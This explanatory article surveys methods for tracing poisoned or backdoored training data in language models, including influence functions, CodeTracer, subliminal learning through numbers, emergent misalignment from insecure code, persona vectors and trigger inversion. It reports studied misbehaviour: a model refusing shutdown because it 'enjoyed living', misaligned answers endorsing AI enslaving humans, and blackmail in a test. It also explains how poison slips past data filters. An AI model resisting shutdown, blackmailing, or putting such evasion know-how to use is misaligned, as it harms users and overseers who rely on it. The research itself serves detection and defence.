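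Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI assistant was asked to consent to being shut down, and it refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers looked for pretraining text that made this answer more likely. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top result was a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave behind Hal, their spacecraft's computer. The second described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, most results had little in common with the answer except shared words, such as a news report about a government with "no right to continue existing".

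The results support an ordinary explanation for the refusal, that the model had learned from stories about machines and people who don't want to die. An investigator who had seen only the refusal might have suspected tampering instead. The results don't prove the ordinary explanation, because the researchers studied pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. The researchers describe the scores as evidence about what a model could produce before fine-tuning, not about why the finished assistant gave this answer.

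Ordinary behaviour also rarely comes from a single training example. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight outputs whose scores the researchers plotted, no sequence had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. A backdoor could well look different, since the model would learn it only from the poisoned examples.

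The researchers found that text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A document that describes a backdoor's effect before its trigger would therefore probably get a low score. They also found that text whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant, so they marked it as spurious and usually left it out of their lists. They say they don't know whether these cases are errors of the algorithm. A short trigger followed by a short response might produce this pattern, so an investigator looking for poison should not discard such text without checking it.

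### How accurate the scores are on language models

Retraining was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of adjusting the finished model slightly towards an example while keeping its other outputs nearly the same. EK-FAC did about as well on this test as the slower method with many small steps, and better than multiplying gradients. But training may also reorganise a model's internal representations, and Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss such effects.

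A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion weights each, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. Whenever the model then gave a harmful answer, an influence method should have ranked one of those 20 as the most influential training example. With 230 harmless examples in the mix, the three methods tested did this 0.1% to 7.3% of the time on Llama 2 and 10.0% to 21.2% of the time on Mistral. A random choice would be right 8% of the time.

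A much simpler method, ranking training examples by how similar their activations are to those of the output, was right 97.7% and 96.0% of the time. It was less good at finding all the harmful examples, with 51.3% of them in its top 20 on Llama 2 and only 16.1% on Mistral. The results for backdoors were similar. The influence methods put an example with the right trigger first 72% to 82% of the time when the data contained one trigger, but only 16.3% to 42.6% of the time when it contained five. Ranking by activation similarity stayed above 95%.

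These results count against the methods tested, but EK-FAC was not among them. The test also favours methods that measure similarity, because Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples caused the harmful answers and did not check this by retraining. A method that recognises harmful text will do well on this test even if it cannot tell which examples caused the answers.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by making up facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on invented functions (such as one that always returns the same value) and invented rules for sorting objects. The model could only have learned these facts from the fine-tuning documents, so the researchers knew which documents were behind each answer. They worded their questions differently from all the documents and varied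 the number of documents for each fact.

With a single document per function, TRAK put the right document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's top 50 contained less than 10% of the right ones, and EK-FAC's contained 45%. TRAK found almost none of the right documents once the data included others that resembled the question but concerned a different function. On the sorting rules, no gradient method found more than 32% of the right documents. Similarity of activations had worked well in the earlier study but did poorly throughout this one, perhaps because a question and the document that answers it no longer looked alike.

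The drop with 50 documents is bad news for tracing poison, because an attacker typically plants many documents that teach the same thing. Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few tokens carry the fact. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives probability $p$ to a token, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

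The factor is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so a token counts less the better the model has learned it. A model has learned a successful backdoor very well, so the backdoor's tokens count for little.

The researchers switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per function, the simplest gradient method found 1% of the right documents before these changes. It found 30% with the top tokens alone, 35% with the new loss alone, and 100% with both. Across several methods, the two changes together raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On an existing benchmark, the new loss also improved how well the scores predicted the results of retraining, by a factor of up to 4.9. Some of the earlier failures may therefore come from details that are easy to fix, although these tests used invented facts rather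 than backdoors, and the model had learned them in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Other recent work is still cautious. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of actually changing a language model's training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could report only the method that supports their claim. If a developer uses attribution to blame a data supplier, it should therefore matter whether a second method gives the same result.

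### Searching for poisoned instructions with influence scores

An investigator may also want to use influence before knowing of any bad output. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, tried this with EK-FAC on a small Google model. The fine-tuning data had 50,000 examples from ten tasks, 1,000 of which paired a certain name with a positive label. Li scored the influence of the training examples on a set of test sentences, then reversed the sentiment of those sentences and scored the examples again. An ordinary example that helps the model recognise praise should have the opposite effect on the reversed sentences. A poisoned example trains the model to react to the name, which remains in the reversed sentences, so its score should stay strong and keep its sign.

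Only 23 of the first version's 653 alarms were correct, a precision of 3.5%, which is too low for the alarms to be of much use. Li had also made the task easier by choosing the 100 test sentences with the most trigger words, which a real investigator couldn't do. A summary table gives this version the same precision but 100% recall, on a set of 1,000 examples of which 3.3% were poisoned. That would mean flagging about 940 of the 1,000, so the two accounts can't describe the same run.

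Li then altered the test sentences in six ways and combined the results. The table converts the reported rates into numbers of examples, assuming that 33 of the 1,000 examples in the set were poisoned.

| Rule for flagging an example | Poisoned examples found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Influence varies strongly between alterations | 33 of 33 | about 17 |
| Several kinds of alteration agree that it is suspicious | 30 of 33 | 0 |

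This is a large improvement, but it is unclear why it works. The original idea was that a poisoned example's influence stays the same when the sentence changes, whereas the first rule in the table flags the examples whose influence changes most. Li also reports that removing the flagged examples restored normal behaviour, but the poison had only raised the share of positive answers from 62.1% to 64.4% across 32 test tasks.

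The planted behaviour was clearer in a second experiment, where a model fine-tuned on school maths problems answered with a fixed phrase whenever the name appeared. This experiment used only one kind of alteration. Six of the ten most suspicious examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. After Li removed all 100 and retrained the model, it stopped producing the phrase. This is surprising because about 75 examples, or 1% of the data, were poisoned, so about 60 must have remained. Removing 100 random examples for comparison would show whether choosing examples by influence score made the difference.

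Memory limits ruled out the combined method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. A simple threshold found all the poisoned examples, but when 5% of the data was poisoned its precision was only 5.9%, compared with 5% for flagging every example. The tests therefore don't show that the combined method works on anything larger than the first small model. Scoring 1,000 examples for that model took up to four hours on one high-end processor.

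Influence did at least work better than checking the examples with the highest loss, a common way to find wrong labels. Li found no poison among the 1,000 examples with the highest loss, presumably because the model had learned the link between the name and the label so well that the poisoned examples no longer looked like mistakes.

### CodeTracer

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which needs no gradients. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads a user's report of harmful code and writes a structured summary of what makes the code unsafe, leaving out details such as variable names. A second program turns the harmful code and every function in the fine-tuning data into lists of numbers that are close together for similar code. It scores each file by its most similar function, so that unrelated code in the file doesn't hide a match, and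 keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of these files for the unsafe logic described in the summary.

The researchers tested CodeTracer on a code-completion model fine-tuned on 80,000 ordinary Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. They tried eight attacks, each with three kinds of insecure code. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the ten methods they compared it with nearly always missed more than a third, and often more than three quarters. The attacks initially worked on 17% to 89% of the test prompts, but on 3% or less after the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, which is good evidence that it had found the cause. A search took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer still worked with 8 million clean files and against two attacks designed to fool it.

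CodeTracer's false positive rate rounds to 0.00, but it still wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files each time. Because poison is so rare in this dataset, only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned in the attacks that used 20 poisoned files, and 72% to 83% in the one attack that used 140. Deleting a few dozen clean files from 80,000 does no harm, but accusing the people who wrote them would be harmful.

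Help Net Security also questions the low false positive rate, which means little unless the clean files include enough of the three kinds of insecure code, since these also occur in legitimate software. Some of the files flagged by mistake may contain such code without being part of an attack. CodeTracer could not distinguish them from poisoned files, because it compares code with code and never examines the model. A legitimate file with insecure code could even have contributed to the behaviour. The method can also give misleading results if the report of the behaviour is false, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports.

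Gao and colleagues rule out gradient methods because developers don't keep the gradients from training. This objection holds for some methods, but influence functions compute gradients after training from the finished weights and the data, and a developer has both. The amount of computation they require is a better reason to avoid them. The main comparison covered ten methods but not EK-FAC or TRAK, and several of the ten were designed for other tasks, such as finding which retrieved document a chatbot's answer came from. CodeTracer's lead over these ten methods therefore doesn't show that it would beat a well-tuned influence method.

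### Matching the text

Searching the training data for the words in the output takes the least computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. Within seconds, it finds passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. An investigator could use such a tool to check whether a strange phrase was in the data and which websites it came from. A match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer, though, because a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them.

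BM25, a standard search formula that matches text loosely and gives more weight to rare words, did well in every setting Yu and colleagues tested, including those where the gradient methods failed. The invented functions had unique names, which made them easy to search for. Many backdoors might also be easy to search for, because a rare trigger or an unusual line of code makes a good search term. It makes sense to try a search first, since it takes very little compute and doesn't need access to the weights.

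But a search only finds poisoned examples that resemble the output. The passages that most influenced the largest model's answer about being shut down shared few words with that answer, so a search would probably have missed the scene with Hal. Code with the same flaw can also look different, so CodeTracer compares what the code does. This only works if the training example contains the unsafe behaviour. A search can't find the source of a trait that a model picked up from data with no visible connection to it.

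## Compromised data that looks harmless to a reader

Two findings published since 2025 show that training examples need not resemble the behaviour they teach. A model can learn a preference from data with no visible connection to that preference, and data with one narrow fault can change a model's behaviour on subjects that do not appear in the data.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often use distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le et al., 2026) tests whether a student can acquire traits that the outputs do not show. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to prefer owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation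 in the expected format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal in many different ways, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without this training.

They call this subliminal learning. The effect appeared across ten animals and trees, but not when the teacher wasn't told to prefer anything. Numbers from teachers that preferred other animals did not make the student choose owls more often either, so the cause was the teacher's preference, not the format of the data.

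The same thing happened with a more serious trait, misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes it give hostile or harmful answers on other subjects too. They had this model generate numbers and removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Training on worked solutions to school maths problems had a similar effect (about 8%, against less than 1% for the controls), although the filter had removed wrong solutions and any sign of misalignment.

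The preference did not pass between most pairs of different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started training from the same weights. This suggests that the filters did not miss a readable hint, since any model should be able to learn from one. GPT-4.1 nano learned the preference when trained on the numbers, but its preferences stayed the same when the numbers were only in its prompt. This is discouraging for an investigator who wants a language model to read suspect data.

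The effect was less consistent in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that a favourite animal is a simple trait and that more complex traits need further study.

### Why the two models must be related

Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this can happen in any neural network if teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose one small training step changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. Its output on some input $x$ then changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student now takes one step to bring its own output on $x$ closer to the teacher's. If it minimises the squared difference, its weights change by

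$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's and usually points partly in the same direction. Because the teacher's step reduced the loss on some task, a small enough student step reduces it too, even if the input $x$ is unrelated to the task. The student learns nothing only if $J\Delta_T=0$, which means that training did not change the teacher's output on $x$.

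For example, suppose a teacher and a student model each compute $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and a model's output on the input $(1,1)$ measures the trait. Both start with weights $(0,0)$, and training moves the teacher to $(1,1)$, which gives it a trait score of 2. The student is then trained to match the teacher's output of 1 on the input $(1,0)$ alone. This raises its first weight to 1 and its trait score from 0 to 1. If the student had started at $(3,0)$, the same training would have lowered its first weight to 1 and its trait score from 3 to 1.

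The proof covers a single small step. It does not directly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher there only had an instruction in its prompt and its weights had not changed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The idea is that an instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers builds a similar vector into the student. Let $h$ be a model's activations at the point where its reply begins. The two vectors are averages over many prompts $x$:

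$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait instruction},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral instruction},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, the two vectors became closely aligned as training went on. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine between the vectors stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Blank and colleagues added $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original Qwen model, it expressed the trait without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the trait. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers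 acquired almost none of the trait.

This account also predicts which preferences transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. Steering could not make Qwen prefer four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and preferences for those four did not pass to students either. The same account explains why the teacher and student must be related. A steering vector changes what a model says about animals and, slightly, the numbers it produces, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the statements about animals but leaves the changes in the numbers, which a model that represents the same concept differently cannot use.

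The explanation is incomplete, because a single steering vector did not reproduce everything one student had learned. *Beyond Owls* (2026) studied students that had acquired skills instead of preferences, including a counting task. One student was right 11.1% of the time on counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training had not included. A steering vector tuned directly on the task scored 0.0%, about the same as the untrained model.

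It is also unclear how many developers are exposed. Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights of three open models, the students did not acquire the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes the same claim in its title. It also points out that OpenAI, whose models gave the most reliable results, does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results also depend on LoRA.

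An investigator who has the model from before the fine-tuning can compute $v_{\text{student}}$ without knowing the trait. They could then add it to the original model and see how its answers change. Blank and colleagues did not test this as a way to audit an unknown model, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that such differences can reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tuning set. An average over prompts without a trigger would probably reveal much less about a backdoor.

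### Traits inherited from an unrelated teacher

Students can also inherit unwanted traits from teachers that started from different weights. In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash that remained despite attempts to filter them out of its fine-tuning data. The model expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

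The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these habits. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only the answers. The student doubted the date and used blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but mostly did not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data. The team regards this as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. The distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, whichever model had written the answers.

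They then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. When the researchers used the Olmo answers for those prompts and kept Gemini's for the rest, the doubts about the date went away. Dropping those prompts from the training set changed almost nothing. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led to role play.

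This matters for anyone who wants to measure what a group of examples did. The usual definition of their effect compares the trained model with one trained without them, and by that definition the 734 answers had almost no effect. Replacing a set $S$ with other answers $S'$ to the same prompts measures something else:

$$\Delta_f(S\to S')=\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(D))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(A((D\setminus S)\cup S'))\big]$$

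As before, $A(D)$ is the model that results from training on the dataset $D$, and $f$ measures the behaviour. If an investigator only removes the suspect answers, the model still has to respond when a date comes up, and it may generalise from the many Gemini answers that remain. Replacing the suspect answers gives the model a different way to respond.

Replacing answers can remove a trait even if the old answers were not its only source, because the new ones may counteract it. The team partly addressed this with the reverse test. Using Gemini's answers for the date prompts alone, and Olmo's for all the others, was enough to bring the doubts back. The evidence on blackmail is weaker because nearly every replacement affected it, including one that involved only 89 prompts. The team still does not know which examples, or which of their properties, cause the traits to persist after filtering.

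### Narrow faults with broad effects

The hostile teacher in the number experiments came from an earlier discovery. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

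A security expert could have recognised the flaws in the code, but would have found it much harder to guess that they would affect the model's opinions about people. In a control experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same kind of code did not make the model broadly misaligned. A scanner such as Semgrep would have flagged both datasets, so scanning would not have shown which one would cause broad misalignment. The datasets differed in what the answers implied about the assistant, which in the first dataset was secretly harming its users.

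The broad change can also appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain marker was in the prompt, and its answers to unrelated questions were also misaligned only when the marker was present.

### The persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad data and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, then raised or suppressed the highest-ranked ones and checked how the answers changed.

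The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the other features related to sarcasm or satire. Raising the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

They also mixed good and bad advice in different proportions. The model became broadly misaligned once bad advice made up between 25% and 75% of the data, depending on the subject. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the test questions produced no misaligned answers. An investigator watching this feature could have noticed a problem that ordinary testing missed.

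However, the researchers identified the feature using models they knew to be misaligned, and they had the original model for comparison. Someone checking an unfamiliar model for the same fault could now look at the same feature, but another kind of bad data might affect a different one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour, perhaps because this misalignment, unlike a backdoor, showed up on ordinary prompts.

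Individual neurons may serve the same purpose without a dictionary of features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in test models, including examples of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning.

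### Scoring training data with persona vectors

OpenAI's comparison requires a model that has already trained on the bad data. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to screen the data before training, if the investigator can name the trait to look for. Its main examples were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts.

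To find the direction for a trait, a language model first writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be malicious and to be helpful, and a list of questions that might bring out the difference. The researchers have the model under study answer the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model confirms which answers show the trait. They average the activations over the words of each answer and subtract one group's average from the other's:

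$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[h\mid\text{answer shows the trait}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h\mid\text{answer does not}\big]$$

They do this for every layer and keep the layer where adding $v$ changes the model's behaviour most effectively.

To screen a dataset of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, they also have the model write its own answer $y_i'$ to each prompt before any fine-tuning. The score is the average difference between the two answers along the trait's direction:

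$$\Delta P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The subtraction is important because answers to questions about crime might all lie far along the direction for evil, but they will not change the model much if it would have answered in the same way. A high score means that the training answers lie further along the direction than the model's own answers, so training on them should push the model towards the trait.

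On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the score predicted well how strongly each trait would appear after fine-tuning. It did so even for some datasets that seemed unrelated to the trait, such as maths problems with mistakes in the solutions, which made the models more likely to give evil answers. The researchers then scored real conversations between users and chatbots. After a language model removed the conversations that openly showed a trait, training on the remaining high-scoring ones still strengthened it. For sycophancy, the high-scoring conversations included requests for romantic role play, which few people would have thought to filter out as a source of sycophancy.

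Writing a new answer to every prompt takes a lot of compute for a large dataset. More fundamentally, the method checks only the traits on the investigator's list. Someone who screened Cloud and colleagues' numbers for evil and sycophancy would have had no reason to check for a fondness for owls. The results also don't show whether a list of numbers would shift the activations enough for this score to detect even a trait the investigator did check for.

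### Tracing and replacing the documents behind a hidden trait

Tracing emergent misalignment with data attribution requires expressing the behaviour in a form from which the method can compute a gradient. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a free software library for data attribution, suggests generating several answers to a prompt that brings out the behaviour, having a language model grade how strongly each answer shows it, and tracing the graded answers back to the training data. Filtering out the examples found this way reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful text, and in some cases more. Since the test involved retraining without these examples, the result is good evidence that they contributed to the misalignment.

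A trait spread thinly across a whole dataset is harder to trace. Suppose every poisoned example shifts some measurement by 5% of its standard deviation. A test that classifies examples individually would be right about 51% of the time. But the average over 10,000 poisoned examples would differ from the average over 10,000 clean ones by about 3.5 standard errors, which is difficult to explain by chance. Comparing whole datasets may therefore reveal a signal that no filter working on single examples could detect. Blank and colleagues observed such a signal in the owl-type data, whose gradients had a small but consistent component along the teacher's steering vector.

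In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that some poisoned datasets kept their effect after data-level filtering, and they recommend examining the trained model as well. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the poisoned and clean datasets from that work in *GhostBusters*, a post from November 2026, to test whether one can identify and remove the hidden trait. Their method for identifying it is called GradDiff.

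Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) reports the results of these tests. It is a satirical summary written by a language model, so the figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. The data consisted of 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart. A student model trained on the poisoned answers became favourable to one of four entities: Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

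As its name suggests, GradDiff appears to compare the gradients from the poisoned answers with those from the clean ones. It outputs labeled features without being given the entity to look for. Its labels were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, which fit the four entities well. ActDiff, a competing method that presumably compares activations instead of gradients, produced labels less clearly connected with the entities.

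This would be a useful lead, but it would not identify the trait. "US politics" does not identify Reagan or show that the student will favour him, and British spelling could mean only that a British writer had contributed to the data. An investigator would still have to question the model about each theme. GradDiff may also depend on the clean twins. If so, it suits a developer who can have a model known to be clean answer the same prompts, but not someone who has only the suspect data.

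The removal experiments started from a known trait and looked for the documents to drop or replace. Two of the methods for choosing documents were a language-model judge, which reads them, and MAGIC, which estimates each document's effect by differentiating through the whole training run. Both greatly reduced the trait. Replacing documents with their clean twins generally worked better than dropping them, as in the Gemini experiments. Replacing randomly chosen documents also helped, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data.

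Rosser and colleagues also introduced SwapMagic, a method designed for replacing documents. The table shows how often the student mentioned the favoured entity after the researchers replaced only 1% of the poisoned documents, about 40 of the 4,000.

| How the researchers chose the documents | Mention rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
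| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Surprisingly, replacing so few documents halved a trait that 4,000 documents had taught. A small number of documents may have caused much of the effect. Alternatively, the chosen clean answers may push the model away from the trait, in which case they could weaken it even if the documents they replaced were not the main cause. The judge's weak result at least suggests that the most important documents did not look the most suspicious.

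These methods took a lot of time and computation even on a model with 12 billion weights, and may be difficult to apply to the largest models. Rosser and colleagues themselves call the test unrealistically favourable, according to Barlark. Every answer in the poisoned set came from one teacher with one hidden preference and had a clean counterpart, which most developers could not expect to have for data they bought or collected from the web.

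## Reconstructing a hidden trigger from the model alone

Someone who downloads a model usually has neither its training data nor a clean version to compare it with. But a backdoored model has to respond to its trigger, so an investigator may be able to work out the trigger from the weights. Researchers call this trigger inversion. It can give unusually direct evidence, because the investigator can add the reconstructed trigger to ordinary inputs and see whether the model misbehaves.

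### The smallest change that forces a label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known version of this for image classifiers. Making a network classify pictures of many different traffic signs as speed limits normally takes a large change to the pictures. If the network has a backdoor triggered by a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, changing 16 pixels is enough. A class is therefore suspect if an unusually small change can move every picture into it.

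The method takes each class $y_t$ in turn and searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that push pictures into it. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the altered picture is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture; where it is 0, the picture stays as it was. The search then solves

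$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ puts the altered pictures into class $y_t$, and the second is the total size of the mask. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that $f$ still puts more than 99% of the altered pictures into $y_t$. Like training, the search uses gradient descent, but it changes the mask and the pattern instead of the weights. The investigator needs some clean pictures $X$ but no poisoned ones.

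This produces a pattern for every class, even in a clean network, so the investigator still has to decide whether the smallest one is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues score a pattern of size $s$ by

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as infected if its pattern is smaller than the median and scores above 2.

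Suppose a network has five classes, whose patterns have sizes 20, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and their median is 5. The first class scores $80/(1.4826\times5)$, or about 10.8, and no other class scores above 1.4. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the first class would score only 1.98, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. With five numbers, that version of the score cannot exceed 2, however extreme the outlier.

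The researchers tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The smallest pattern scored above 3 in all six and below 2 in the clean versions. In four of the six, the method flagged only the infected class. In a network that distinguished 1,283 faces, it also flagged 23 clean classes. A threshold of 2 is lenient with so many classes. If the pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 would fall that far below the median by chance.

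### What the reconstructed pattern can and cannot reveal

The reconstructed pattern may not look like the trigger the attacker used. In the digit network, it was in the right place but had a size of 12 instead of 16. In a face-recognition network from an earlier study, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and appeared in another part of the picture. Still, the reconstructed triggers had attack success rates above 97.5% in all six networks and strongly activated the neurons most closely associated with the backdoor. In the digit network, the average activation of these neurons was 1.19 on clean pictures, 4.20 with the reconstruction and 4.74 with the original. An investigator can therefore use the pattern to demonstrate the backdoor, but should be careful about searching old data for pictures that contain it.

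Reconstruction may also find only one of several triggers. When the researchers planted nine triggers for the same class, a single run found one of them.

The outlier test misses other backdoors too. When the trigger in the traffic-sign network was a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the search found a pattern as large as those for the clean classes. When more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected, small patterns were too common to be outliers. The search still found the right triggers in that case, so someone who looked at the patterns could have recognised them.

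A backdoor that works only on pictures from one class is harder to find, because the method has to test every pair of classes. The search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, in the network with 1,283 faces. At that speed, testing every pair would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for this case but did not evaluate it in detail.

Using a mask also means assuming that the trigger is a fixed pattern in fixed pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that methods with this assumption fail to detect triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture. Casper and colleagues also had trouble with style triggers.

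### Why the same search fails on text

A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4\times10^{22}$, possible five-token triggers. At a billion candidates per second, trying them all would take about a million years.

Text triggers are hard to reconstruct not only because there are so many candidates, but also because tokens are discrete. A grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels with 256 shades has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possibilities, but Neural Cleanse doesn't have to try them one by one. It can make a pixel slightly lighter and measure whether that helped. Nothing exists halfway between two tokens, so a gradient can point in a direction where there is no actual word.

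The investigator of a language model also doesn't know what the backdoor does. With a classifier, the investigator can try each class in a short list, but a language model's planted response can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), count $32{,}000^7$ possibilities for one short propaganda sentence. They used four existing methods for text to search for the trigger and the response together in a Llama 2 model they had poisoned. The loss swung up and down over 1,000 steps, and none of the methods found the trigger or the response.

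A phrase that reliably changes a model's output may not be a backdoor trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" because of its ordinary meaning. A search for triggers has to exclude such words, or it will report them as evidence of a backdoor.

### Searching for the planted response

BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. In training, the model learns to predict each token of that response from everything before it, including the response's earlier tokens. Given the first token, the model may therefore produce the rest even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about training, that the average probability of these later tokens stays above a lower bound.

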